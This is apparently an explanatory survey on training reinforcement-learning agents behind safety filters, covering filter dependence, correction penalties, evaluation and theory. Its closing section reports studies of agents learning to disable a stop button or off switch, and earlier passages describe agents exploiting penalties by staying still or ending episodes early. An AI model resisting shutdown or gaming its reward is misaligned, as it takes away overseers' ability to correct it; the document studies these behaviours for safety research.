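The filter was essential for safety during training but contributed little to the final return. Safe starts alone came within one point of the full combination's return, a small gap given standard deviations of 13 to 17 points. The penalty made no clear difference to the return once the researchers added the other two changes.

### Returns with and without the filter

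The same researchers then varied the weight of the correction penalty, using all three changes. For comparison, they trained policies with none of the changes but with a constant penalty for breaking the limits. They tested every policy with and without the filter:

| Training | Penalty weight | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Jerkiness, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, penalty for violations | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
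| | 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 |
| | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| | 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 |
| Filter, penalty for corrections | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

With the filter on, a weight of 1 gives the highest average return, although its lead over 0.1 and 10 is small compared with the spread. But this policy's average return falls from 214 to 31 when the filter is off, and an engineer who tested only with the filter on would miss this drop. A drone that stayed about a metre from its reference point for 250 steps would also earn 31. With a weight of 10, the average return is about 3 points lower than with a weight of 1 when the filter is on, but it doesn't fall when the filter is off.

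Despite the match at a weight of 10, the standard deviation of the return rises from 14 with the filter to 50 without it, which suggests that some flights or some trained policies still did badly. At a weight of 100, it rises only from 13 to 19.

Return is also a poor measure of safety, because the reward doesn't count violations. Without the filter, every policy in the table broke the limits, though higher weights led to fewer violations. With a weight of 10, the drone therefore no longer needed the filter to track the path, on average, but still needed it to stay within its limits.

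The policies that trained without a filter, by contrast, lose between 8 and 22 points when the filter is switched on, and those with the smallest penalty for violations lose the most. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since part of the path lies outside the limits and an unfiltered drone can earn reward there. The rest probably comes from how the policy and the filter interact.

### Chattering

When a policy keeps steering a drone towards a point just outside its limits, the filter pushes the drone back, and then the policy steers it outward again. This chattering adds unnecessary movement and lowers tracking accuracy.

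The jerkiness figures above are only an indirect sign of chattering, because rapid movements unrelated to the filter also raise them. Each figure is the square root of the sum of the squared rates of change in the controls, where each rate is the change between successive steps divided by the length of a step.

Policies trained without the filter or a penalty for violations scored 16.4 for chattering. Filtering the training actions lowered the score to 9.5 even without a penalty, presumably because the agent experienced the return lost to chattering. Higher penalty weights lowered it further, to 3.0. However, a policy trained without the filter but with a strong penalty for violations reached 3.2. Staying away from the limits seems enough to prevent most chattering, whether or not the agent trains with the filter.

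Another option is to change the filter instead of the policy. The usual predictive filter makes the smallest possible correction at the current step, even if this forces much larger corrections later. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe a filter that minimises a weighted sum of corrections over several steps, using a prediction of what the policy will propose. In tests on a real drone following a path that ran outside its limits, the filter reduced oscillation from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. With a horizon of ten steps, jerkiness fell by 80% and the largest correction by over 30%.

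This fix needs no retraining, so it suits a policy that has already finished training. In the drone experiments with different penalty weights, every test already used a two-step version of the filter, so the differences in jerkiness between those policies remained even with that improvement.

#### Results on a real drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained policies in a simulation with random disturbances and flew them on a real Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. The quadrotor had to complete a flat figure of eight twice in 15 seconds while staying within 0.95 metres of the centre in each direction. They flew each policy five times with the filter on. The highest possible return was 375.

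| Training | Penalty weight | Return | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, penalty for violations | 0 | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| | 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 |
| Filter, penalty for corrections | 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 |
| | 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 |
| | 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 |

Training with the filter raised the return by up to 20% over training without a filter or a penalty, a larger gain than in the first simulation. The researchers suggest that the filter had to be more conservative on the real drone, so it changed the task more for a policy trained without it. But training with a penalty for violations and no filter achieved nearly the same return, with smoother controls. The filter again helped mainly during training, when violations occurred in 2.7% to 11.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% with the penalty alone.

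### How the best weight depends on the task

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* tried four weights of the squared penalty on the tasks described earlier, with the filter treated as part of the environment. Each cell gives the average return and the number of corrections per episode:

| Task and algorithm | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
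| Drone, TD3 | −49.4, 194 | −49.8, 170 | −43.8, 64 | −43.3, 66 | −42.8, 46 |
| Pendulum, A2C | −177.1, 170 | −32.9, 1 | −24.6, 0.5 | −114.2, 51 | −156.4, 39 |
| Energy, TD3 | −16.1, 17 | −18.7, 3 | −20.0, 0.4 | −23.1, 0 | −20.9, 0 |
| Navigation, TD3 | −34.2, 84 | −34.2, 86 | −32.7, 80 | −39.1, 94 | −48.1, 97 |
| Navigation, A2C | −19.5, 57 | −22.0, 66 | −41.3, 97 | −50.2, 100 | −56.1, 100 |

Every penalty weight except the smallest helps on the drone, where the best action is often well inside the safe set. On the pendulum, a moderate weight greatly improves A2C, but a weight of 2 removes most of that gain.

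With TD3 on the energy task, the penalty eliminated the corrections, but the return fell. This looks like the overcautious policy in the one-dimensional example. An engineer who looked only at the intervention rate would choose one of the worst policies in that row. With A2C, however, the penalty reduced corrections from about 17 to 2 on the same task and slightly improved the return.

In navigation, high penalty weights made everything worse, including the number of corrections, which the penalty was meant to reduce. A policy that no longer reaches its goal may spend more time beside an obstacle and need more corrections.

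The penalty can also lower returns when the filter has little to correct. On the pendulum, TD3 needed almost no corrections even without a penalty, but a penalty weight of 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5. Corrections early in training may have made the learned policy too cautious.

### Spacecraft docking with the filter on and off

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its return and success drop significantly when the filter is off. They tested every agent with the filter on and off. Their penalty for each intervention was constant. In the docking tasks it was 0.001, and a successful docking earned 1. An episode could last 1,000 steps, so an agent that triggered the filter at every step could lose as much as it gained by docking.

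These are the PPO results behind the two late-switching filters, one of which checks safety by simulation and the other by formula.

| Task | Filter's check | Penalty | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | simulation | no | 92% | 34% |
| 2D | simulation | yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D | simulation | no | 50% | 44% |
| 3D | simulation | yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D | formula | no | 85% | 83% |
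| 2D | formula | yes | 88% | 89% |

The penalty seems to have worked in the 3D task. In 2D with the simulation-based filter, it reduced the drop from 58 points to 27, but it also lowered success with the filter on. Results differed widely between random seeds, and some agents in the groups with a large drop had not become dependent on the filter. Hamilton and colleagues describe dependence as a chance outcome that a penalty makes less likely. They did not test other penalty sizes.

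Agents trained with the formula-based filter and no penalty learned to dock without the filter, but they relied on it to obey the speed limits, which are also part of the task. With the filter off, they broke the limits on 155 steps of an average 230-step episode, or 67%. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty did so on 51% of steps. With the penalty, the figure was about 1 step in a 703-step episode.

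On the pendulum, removing the filter made almost no difference for PPO. SAC agents also barely depended on the filter, but the averages for those trained without a penalty imply that exactly one of 1,000 test episodes failed, after seven steps. Failures this rare are easy to miss with fewer tests. Hamilton and colleagues found that SAC agents depended on the filter less often than PPO agents, but this is weak evidence because SAC rarely succeeded at docking.

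Of the methods they tested, training without a filter and penalising violations was the most consistent when the agent was evaluated without a filter. When the agent has to stay safe during training, they recommend using a filter and penalising the agent for the filter's corrections.

### Training with a filter and deploying without it

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes three ways to combine a filter with learning. An engineer can add the filter only at deployment, in which case the policy may never learn to be safe. Filtering during training makes exploration safer, but the policy may come to rely on the filter. Filter-aware learning also uses the corrections, the safety margin or a safety loss in training, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions itself.

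Yang and colleagues chose filter-aware learning so that they could remove the filter after training. A filter is harder to run reliably on a humanoid robot, which has limited onboard computing power and noisy position estimates from its sensors. They therefore used a barrier filter and a penalty only in simulation.

They first tested this on a simple robot that had to cross a flat area without touching obstacles or walls. They trained four versions with PPO and tested them in 1,000 random layouts:

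| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The first two policies look the same with the filter on, but without it the unpenalised one succeeds less often than a policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. The docking task showed the same pattern, which suggests that training with a filter can teach an agent a worse policy than ordinary trial and error does.

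Most of the improvement seems to come from the penalty. Training with both the penalty and the filter, rather than the penalty alone, raised success once the filter was removed by only 0.8 percentage points, which is within the error expected from 1,000 tests. The filter helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movement. Success without the filter was then 91.7% for the combined method and 87.6% for the penalty alone. The combined method also avoided violations during training and learned faster than the penalty alone.

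The penalty was heavy, with a weight of 100, compared with rewards of 1 for reaching the goal and 20 for a full-speed step straight towards it. Even so, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%. The higher rate may be acceptable for a robot that can stumble safely, but not for a car.

Yang and colleagues then used the same method to train a Unitree G1 humanoid for two tasks, and ran it without a filter. When an operator commanded the robot to walk into an obstacle, it changed speed and direction to avoid a collision. It also climbed stairs 0.3 metres high. With a policy trained without the filter and penalty, its feet caught on the steps. These demonstrations show that the method can carry over to hardware, but they don't provide a failure rate.

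Training the agent on artificial near-collision states, as Gadipudi and colleagues do (described earlier), is another way to prepare it for the filter's removal. This training covers states that a good filter keeps out of the data, whereas a penalty applies only in states the agent visits.

### Does dependence matter if the filter stays on?

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* acknowledges the main objection to correction penalties, which is that they change the goal of the optimisation. The engineer wants the drone to follow its path, but the agent learns both to follow the path and to avoid corrections, and the penalty's weight determines which matters more.

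An agent can also satisfy such a reward in unintended ways. Suppose a robot earns 1 for passing through a narrow gap, and its exploration noise triggers about 20 corrections on the way. With a penalty of 0.02 per correction, the trip still earns about 0.6. With a penalty of 0.06, it earns about −0.2, so the robot does better by staying where it is. The policy then learns not to move, even though the noise that triggered the corrections may be absent at deployment.

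An agent can also avoid penalties by ending the episode early. Hamilton and colleagues added 5 to their pendulum reward at every step to make it mostly positive. Otherwise, they explain, the agent might learn to end the episode as fast as possible. A large correction penalty could create the same incentive in any task where the agent can end the episode early.

Oh and colleagues avoid these problems by using no penalty. They prove that a policy that keeps its least-restrictive filter at deployment can reach the best safe return even though its reward has no safety term. Zhang and colleagues also leave safety out of the task reward in *FAITH*, because a policy that optimises return and safety together must reconcile conflicting updates. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the robots learn to avoid needless overrides because those overrides make them lose games.

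On this view, dependence is harmless if the filter always stays on, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues agree. The argument is right about the best policy but leaves out how the agent finds it. An override that makes the agent lose a game gives it a reason to change but may not give it a gradient, which is Cao and colleagues' complaint about hard takeovers. A penalty can help. In the one-dimensional example, it makes the gradient about 140 times larger at a mean of 2. So a penalty can be worth using even with a permanent filter if the policy would otherwise learn slowly or get stuck.

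The argument also depends on the filter working. Suppose a filter wrongly passes one unsafe proposal in 10,000. A policy that makes unsafe proposals on 32% of its steps would then execute about 32 unsafe actions in a million steps, compared with 10 for a policy that makes them on 10% of its steps. Filters can also fail completely, for example when a sensor breaks or an optimisation runs out of time. A policy that has not learned to act safely without the filter would then execute its unsafe proposals.

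Dependence on the filter therefore matters least when the filter has a proven guarantee and a reliable backup, and most when it is learned or somebody plans to loosen it. In either case, testing the system in a simulator with the filter off takes little effort and shows how much the system relies on it. The test should measure both violations and return, since the drone and docking policies could look independent on one measure but not the other.

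### Phasing out the penalty or the filter

The weight of a penalty can change during training. In the one-dimensional example, a squared penalty with w = 1 quickly moves the policy's mean from 2 towards 0.61. If the engineer then removes the penalty and keeps the noise at 0.5, the mean drifts up to 0.76, which gives the best result with the filter on. Fading out the penalty therefore suits a permanent filter. If the filter will be removed, this would be a mistake, because the policy would come to depend on the filter again. It makes more sense then to keep the penalty and reduce the noise, which brings the mean close to 0.5 at either weight.

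Few studies test such schedules. Hamilton and colleagues left the size of the penalty to future work, and both studies that compare several weights keep each weight fixed during training. Cao and colleagues' blending method comes closest to an automatic schedule, since the agent learns how late the blending should start.

Another option is to remove the filter gradually during training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that some earlier work did this, but they kept their own filter because they cared about performance with it on. Gradual removal would expose the agent to the near-accidents missing from its data, but on real hardware it would also bring back the danger the filter was meant to prevent.

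*Harness Annealing* (2026) applies staged withdrawal to AI agents that use tools. The external control is a harness, software around the agent that handles part of its work, such as keeping track of the task or checking results. Training starts with the full harness and moves through three stages with less support, until the agent has only its tools. At each stage the agent should take over another job while keeping the ones it has already learned.

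The tests can give the agent less support than it had in training. For example, an agent that has trained down to the third level of the harness is tested at the second, which gives less help. Reaching a stage of the training does not count as proof that the agent has learned the job. The same kind of test would suit a policy behind a safety filter. An engineer could loosen the filter slightly in a simulator and count the violations before deciding whether to loosen it in training.

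## Measuring what the filter costs

Researchers who report that a filter "helps" or "harms" training may be measuring different things. Five quantities often get run together:

| Quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Final return with the filter on | How well will the system perform if the filter stays? |
| Final return with the filter off | How much of the task has the policy itself learned? |
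| Environment steps to a given return | How much practice does the agent need? |
| Computing time | How long does training take in a simulator? |
| Violations during training | How much damage would training do on real hardware? |

A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, measured this for methods that keep safety costs within a budget. None of the methods used a safety filter, but the measures would suit one. For speed, the benchmark uses

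reward efficiency = (average return over the whole of training) / (best final return of any safety method on that task).

A method that learns early scores higher than one that catches up at the end. The safety score is the average cost above the budget over all of training, divided by the budget, so a score of 0.5 means the agent exceeded the budget by half on average.

Of the four methods compared this way, the one with the highest mean reward efficiency, 0.59, also overshot the most during training. On a task where a humanoid had to walk below a speed limit, three of the four exceeded the budget during training but all four were within it at the end, so a table of final results would not have shown the overshoot.

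Even a single measure, such as training speed, can produce very different results depending on the threshold. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that the drone policies trained with filtered actions and safe starts reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than ordinary training, but passed a return of 200 only 2.5 times faster. A fixed return is the better threshold because a policy that ends with a poor return can easily reach 80% of it.

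The step count should also include any practice needed to build the filter, such as the long training of Oh and colleagues' fallback policy.

### What a fair comparison needs

An engineer can measure most of the filter's effects by training three policies (one without a filter, one with a filter, and one with a filter and a correction penalty) and testing each with the filter on and off. Testing the first policy with the filter on shows what happens if the engineer adds the filter only at deployment. If the filter will stay on, filtered training has to beat this result. The other tests show how much each policy depends on the filter and what the penalty changes.

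A fourth policy, with a penalty for violations and no filter, is also worth training. In the drone and docking experiments, penalty-only training did nearly as well as filtered training, or better, so leaving it out can lead readers to attribute to the filter what a penalty alone would have achieved.

Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original code and found three flaws, each of which favoured the safe method:

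- Only the safe agents started from a restricted set of states, so the ordinary agents had to learn the task from a wider range.
- The ordinary agents had to learn to recover from states such as a crash, from which no real machine could recover.
- The researchers tuned the settings of the safe method and left those of the ordinary algorithm at their defaults.

They say almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for these flaws. They name no studies and give no figures here, so the remark is only a warning. They also say many papers show results from a single random seed, which lets researchers pick a lucky run.

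The drone experiment has the first flaw. In the comparison that produced the figure of 2.5 times fewer steps, only the filtered agents had safe starts, while the ordinary agents could begin in states from which a violation was unavoidable. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested safe starts separately, so readers can account for their effect.

The second flaw has no perfect remedy. Hamilton and colleagues end a pendulum episode at the first violation, so the agent never has to learn what to do after a failure. But when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried this, the unfiltered drone policies didn't converge. In such cases, it is best to report results both with and without ending episodes at the first violation.

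Giving every method the same settings doesn't mean they are equally well tuned either, because settings that suit ordinary training may not suit a filtered environment. In Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, changing one general PPO setting, the limit on how far each update can move the policy, raised three methods' rewards on a block-pushing task from 25–34 to about 81. The three methods then overtook one that had been well ahead. A fairer rule is to give every method the same number of tuning runs.

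The benchmark also shows how many seeds a comparison needs. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on each task and calculated how wide the 95% confidence interval would be with fewer runs. On average, it was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Three seeds could also give false confidence, because on two tasks the first three runs happened to agree and gave a narrower interval than all 20.

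With this much uncertainty, a difference of a few per cent between filtered and unfiltered training is little evidence that the filter had an effect. The uncertainty varies with the task and the algorithm. With ten seeds, the interval was only about 5% on the easiest tasks.

### Environment steps and computing time

In the drone simulator, each training step took 11.6 ms with the filter and the other two changes, compared with 2.3 ms for ordinary training. Suppose the filtered agent needs 100,000 steps to reach a return of 200 and the ordinary agent needs 250,000. Filtered training would then take about 19 minutes, about twice as long as ordinary training, which would take just under 10.

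The result changes if each step has another cost, such as a slower simulator. Let c be this extra time in milliseconds. The two methods take equally long when

11.6 + c = 2.5 · (2.3 + c), which gives c = 3.9.

Filtered training therefore becomes faster overall if every step, filtered or not, takes about 4 ms longer. A real drone controlled 50 times a second takes 20 ms per step either way. If the filter finishes its calculation within that time, filtered training needs 2.5 times less flying time because it takes 2.5 times fewer steps.

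This break-even point depends on the baseline. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also compared their fastest-learning filtered version with their fastest-learning unfiltered one, which had a small penalty for violations. The unfiltered version needed only 1.8 times as many steps to pass 200. With 13.5 ms per step for the filtered version and 2.7 ms for the unfiltered one, the same calculation gives a break-even point of 10.8 ms. That is nearly three times the first estimate, but still below the 20 ms of a real drone.

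For their real flights, they trained policies in a slower simulator that also ran the drone's internal software:

| | Fast simulator, ordinary training | Fast simulator, best unfiltered baseline | Slower simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per step without the filter | 2.3 ms | 2.7 ms | 14.4 ms |
| Time per step with the filter | 11.6 ms | 13.5 ms | 16.4 ms |
| Reduction in steps needed to break even | 80% | 80% | 12% |
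| Reduction in steps observed | 60% | 44% | not reported |

In the slower simulator, even a small improvement in learning would make up for the time the filter adds. If the 60% reduction also held there, filtered training would take less than half as long as ordinary training.

The researchers attribute the change to the slower simulator, but the filter was also faster. It added 2 ms to each step instead of 9.3 ms, probably because it planned 10 steps ahead instead of 20 and tracked 6 state variables instead of 12. With the original filter, a step in the slower simulator would have taken about 24 ms.

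Computing time therefore depends as much on the software as on the filter. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) replaces the optimisation solver in a barrier filter with an explicit formula. In tests with Yang and colleagues' training method on a simulated robot moving among obstacles, the formula considerably reduced the average time per training iteration. Yang and colleagues had limited their filter to one constraint at a time because a solver was too slow for training, but the formula makes it practical to use several.

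Fast simulators make this more important. Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark runs thousands of copies of a robot on one graphics processor. It reaches about a million steps per second on some tasks, and its training runs last 500 million steps. A filter that took 9.3 ms per step would add 54 days to a run if it handled the steps one at a time, so it would have to run in parallel as well.

### When filtering speeds up learning

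Suppose a task takes 200 steps, an untrained policy has a 2% chance of crashing at each one, and a crash ends the attempt. The policy reaches the halfway point in about 13% of attempts and the end in about 2%, so most of its data come from the early steps. A filter that prevents the crashes lets the agent practise the later steps too. If the simulator instead continues after a crash, the filter spares the agent from learning about states that a good policy never visits.

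This fits Oh and colleagues' results on the circling task. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also found that filtering sped up learning more in experiments where safety was harder to maintain.

Filtering slows learning when it removes informative data, as in action aliasing, or keeps the agent away from states on the best route that are near the boundary. If unsafe proposals are already rare, a filter can prevent few crashes and adds computing time for little benefit.

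The learning algorithm matters too, but the evidence conflicts. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that PPO benefits more than SAC from training behind a filter. They suggest that PPO gains from guidance towards success because it mostly exploits what it has already learned. SAC places value on untried actions, but the filter always blocks the unsafe ones. In two-dimensional docking, SAC agents trained behind a late-switching filter without a penalty did not improve, but SAC rarely learned to dock even without a filter.

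### A case where removing the filter made results worse

In the experiments of *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), off-policy algorithms did better. The agent had to keep a system stable while sending it as few commands as possible. At each update, it chose a control input and how long to hold it, from 0.05 to 0.4 seconds on the pendulum. The main measure was the mean inter-sample interval, a running average of the time between updates:

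new average = (4 · old average + latest interval) / 5.

A longer average interval between updates means less communication. Over a 50-second episode, an average interval of 0.385 seconds requires about 130 updates, and one of 0.266 seconds requires about 188.

The filter predicted how far the system would have tilted by the next update. If the tilt would exceed a limit, a backup controller took over and used the shortest interval, and the agent lost 100 points of reward. The agent was trying to lengthen the intervals, so an intervention worked against its goal even without the penalty.

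Haroon and colleagues then removed both the filter and its penalty. In a separate test, they replaced the filter with a soft penalty on the same prediction, whose weight rose when predicted violations exceeded 1%. All these agents used DQN, and the figures are average intervals in seconds over three seeds:

| System | Filter and fixed penalty | Neither | Soft penalty, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
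| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 | 0.304 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 | 0.167 | 0.149 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 0.281 | 0.222 | 0.188 |

With the filter and penalty, the intervals were 1.27 to 1.84 times longer. The cart and the quadrotor also stayed closer to their targets.

The ablation removed two things at once, so it can't show how much the filter contributed. The filter seems to have mattered, since a soft penalty alone recovered only part of the loss on the pendulum and none on the other two systems. But a penalty with a changing weight isn't the same as a fixed one, so this evidence is inconclusive. The finished policies triggered the filter on fewer than 2% of steps, which suggests that most of the benefit arose during training.

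The figures also come from the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by average reward per step. By the end of training, the average interval with the filter had fallen to 0.150 seconds on the cart-pole and 0.151 seconds on the quadrotor. The final cart-pole policy with the filter did worse than the best checkpoint without one.

Haroon and colleagues' experiment with a quadrotor in three dimensions had mixed results for the filter, although they call it essential. An SAC agent kept an average interval of about 0.310 seconds without the filter and 0.302 seconds with it. The filter made flight steadier, since the measure of roll nearly doubled without it. These results come from a single training run.

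PPO failed with the same kind of filter. On the pendulum, its best average interval was about 0.09 seconds, because it either chose the shortest interval or kept triggering the filter. The researchers suggest that an algorithm with a replay buffer can learn more from rare, large penalties. Hamilton and colleagues used a far smaller penalty in their docking task, which may be one reason they reached the opposite conclusion about PPO. Neither result supports a general rule about which kind of algorithm suits a filter.

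### What theory says about the cost of safe exploration

Theorists usually count the steps or episodes an agent needs to learn, not the computing time. Most of their results concern limits on expected total cost, which are weaker than a filter's ban on every violation.

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies an agent that explores before it knows its task. The agent uses only a policy known to be safe until its model of the environment is accurate enough. It then runs the policy it is most uncertain about among those whose estimated cost, plus the possible error, stays within the limit.

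Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and ε the acceptable shortfall in the final return. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on the number of episodes are:

- without a safety limit: H·S²·A / ε²
- with safe exploration: (H·S²·A / Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

Here Δ is the gap between the cost limit and the cost of the safest possible policy, and κ is at most the same gap for the agent's starting policy. An episode's total cost is at most 1. The title is accurate when Δ is large. Safe exploration multiplies the main term by 4 at Δ = 0.5 and by 100 at Δ = 0.1. These are upper bounds, so the actual increase may be smaller. A starting policy close to the cost limit also adds episodes, but the number added doesn't grow when the engineer requires a better final policy.

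The proof relies on mixing policies. An agent can follow a risky policy in one episode out of ten and the safe policy in the other nine. Its expected cost can stay within the limit while it still collects a tenth of the data it would get by always following the risky policy. A filter that forbids every crash prevents this mixing, so the result doesn't show that an agent can learn efficiently behind such a filter.

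The safety target also depends on what the agent knows at the start. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) aims for zero violations only when the agent already knows a strictly safe policy. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists, the paper aims to keep the total violation bounded. In a filtered system, the fallback controller supplies the known strictly safe policy.

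Other results concern the safety of the final policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that if this policy is allowed to exceed the cost limit slightly, learning needs about S·A·H³/ε² samples, no more than without a limit. If it is not allowed to exceed the limit at all, the bound rises to S·A·H⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is how far the safest policy's cost falls below the limit. With 100 steps per episode and ζ = 10, the second bound is 100 times the first.

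A better algorithm can't always avoid this increase. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves a lower bound with the same dependence on ζ for a closely related problem with discounted rewards.

Two other papers study constraints closer to those a filter enforces. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) studies an agent that looks for the best of several options and may try only safe settings of each. Its bound again contains a term that grows with the inverse square of the safety margin. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies a limit at every step, so later caution can't make up for an earlier violation. The agent may still violate the limit while exploring, and the bound depends partly on how hard it is to identify the unsafe actions. A valid filter already identifies those actions, so it should save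 the agent that work.

If the filter has to learn the safe set, the number of states can be the main factor in how long exploration takes. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* proves that exploration ends after a number of steps that is at most proportional to the number of states and the visits each one needs. A grid with ten values for each of six variables has a million states. The bound is a worst case because it assumes that every state needs its own visits. The paper also plots the growth of the safe set against elapsed time, which shows whether a method that needs few steps is fast in practice.

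None of these bounds applies to a neural network following a flat critic. They suggest that learning gets much harder as the safety margin shrinks, but they can't be used to predict how long a particular robot will take to train with a particular filter.

### What the warning signs suggest

- A high intervention rate can mean that the policy relies on the filter, that the filter is too cautious or that the task conflicts with it. When Haroon and colleagues fixed the pendulum's update interval at 0.4 seconds, the filter intervened on 80.6% of steps, whatever the agent had learned about control. Check the size of the corrections as well. If they keep growing with an on-policy algorithm, the training data may contain executed actions instead of proposed ones.

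- A flat return can come from a flat critic, a filter that blocks the actions the task needs, or a policy that is already as good as it can be. Train without the filter in a simulator. If the return stays flat there too, suspect the reward or the algorithm's settings. If it rises, try a small correction penalty behind the filter, which should help with a flat critic but can't make a blocked action available.

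- If the return falls when the filter is switched off, the policy depends on it. If the return rises, the filter may be too cautious, the policy may never have learned to work with it, or the task may reward breaking the limits. Count violations in both tests too.

- Wide variation between seeds often means that some runs got stuck or became dependent on the filter while others did not. Look at each run separately, since an average may describe none of them. Then add seeds before comparing methods, and report how many runs failed.

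## When people interrupt or block a learning agent

All the filters described so far need a rule for telling safe actions from unsafe ones. For many tasks nobody can write such a rule, so a person watches the agent and steps in when something looks wrong. People react late, their corrections aren't always good, and they eventually want to stop watching. The agent therefore has to use data that include interventions to learn a policy that works without them.

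### How interruptions bias what an agent learns

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong studied how interruptions can change what an agent learns in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and bring it in. If the agent treats these shutdowns as part of the task, it may learn to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to go out. It might also learn to disable the button that stops it.

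"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. The aim in the filtered environment is the opposite, since the filter is permanent and the agent should take it into account.

Whether an agent achieves this depends on a small detail of the learning rule. Sarsa, like tabular Q-learning, keeps a table of action values Q(s, a). After executing a in state s and reaching s′, the two algorithms move Q(s, a) towards these targets:

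- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually executed next

Suppose the robot earns 0.9 for sorting a box, which keeps it inside, and 1 for going outside. Once outside, it earns 1 for carrying a box in, but if a person interrupts, it returns empty-handed and earns 0. These rewards come from one of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs, as does the discount factor of 0.5. If a person interrupts half of the trips, the values inside the warehouse settle at:

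| Action | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Go outside | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Stay and sort | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Q-learning values going outside at 1 + 0.5 · 2 = 2, because it uses the value of the best next action, carrying a box. The interruptions affect only its value for returning empty-handed, which is 1. Sarsa averages over the actions that actually followed. It values carrying a box at 1.9 and returning empty-handed at 0.9, which average 1.4, so going outside is worth 1 + 0.5 · 1.4 = 1.7. With these rewards, Sarsa values staying inside more than going outside once a person interrupts more than 30% of trips.

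Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing a′ from the agent's own policy, even if the person made the robot do something else. The value of going outside then returns to 2.

An agent that ignores interruptions gets less return while they continue. At the same interruption rate, the Q-learning robot gets a discounted return of about 1.67, while the robot that stays inside gets 1.8. The designers accept that loss because the shutdowns are not evidence of which job matters more.

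### The conditions, and an awkward one

The proof covers environments with finitely many states, where the agent can reach any state from any other. Rewards must be bounded, the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, and random exploration must gradually fall to zero. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often.

This last condition rules out a button that always works. If a person stopped every trip, the robot would never carry a box and could never learn what carrying one is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the interruption fail with a probability that shrinks towards zero. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the button works with probability 1 − c/log(t) at step t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the button still has about a 7% chance of failing at step one million. A smaller c makes the button more reliable, but the agent then learns more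 slowly about the actions that people usually stop. The result is therefore better suited to interruptions whose failure would only be inconvenient than to those that prevent a disaster.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves a weaker version of its main result for an idealised agent that can learn any computable, deterministic environment. It leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can be made safely interruptible as easily.

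### On-policy and off-policy is not the dividing line

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that whether an algorithm ignores interruptions is not determined by whether it is off-policy, like Q-learning, or on-policy, like Sarsa. The repaired Sarsa is still on-policy, yet it ignores interruptions. The paper also extends the Q-learning result from interruptions to any change someone makes to the agent's actions, provided that the agent still tries everything often enough.

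The result also depends on which action the algorithm records. If Q-learning recorded "carry a box" when the person had sent the robot back, the value of going outside would fall to 1.7, as it does with Sarsa. For the reasons given earlier, PPO has to record the proposed action. It estimates the gradient of the return with interventions included, so interruptions should affect what it learns too.

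Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Repaired Sarsa | no | yes |
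| Ordinary Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

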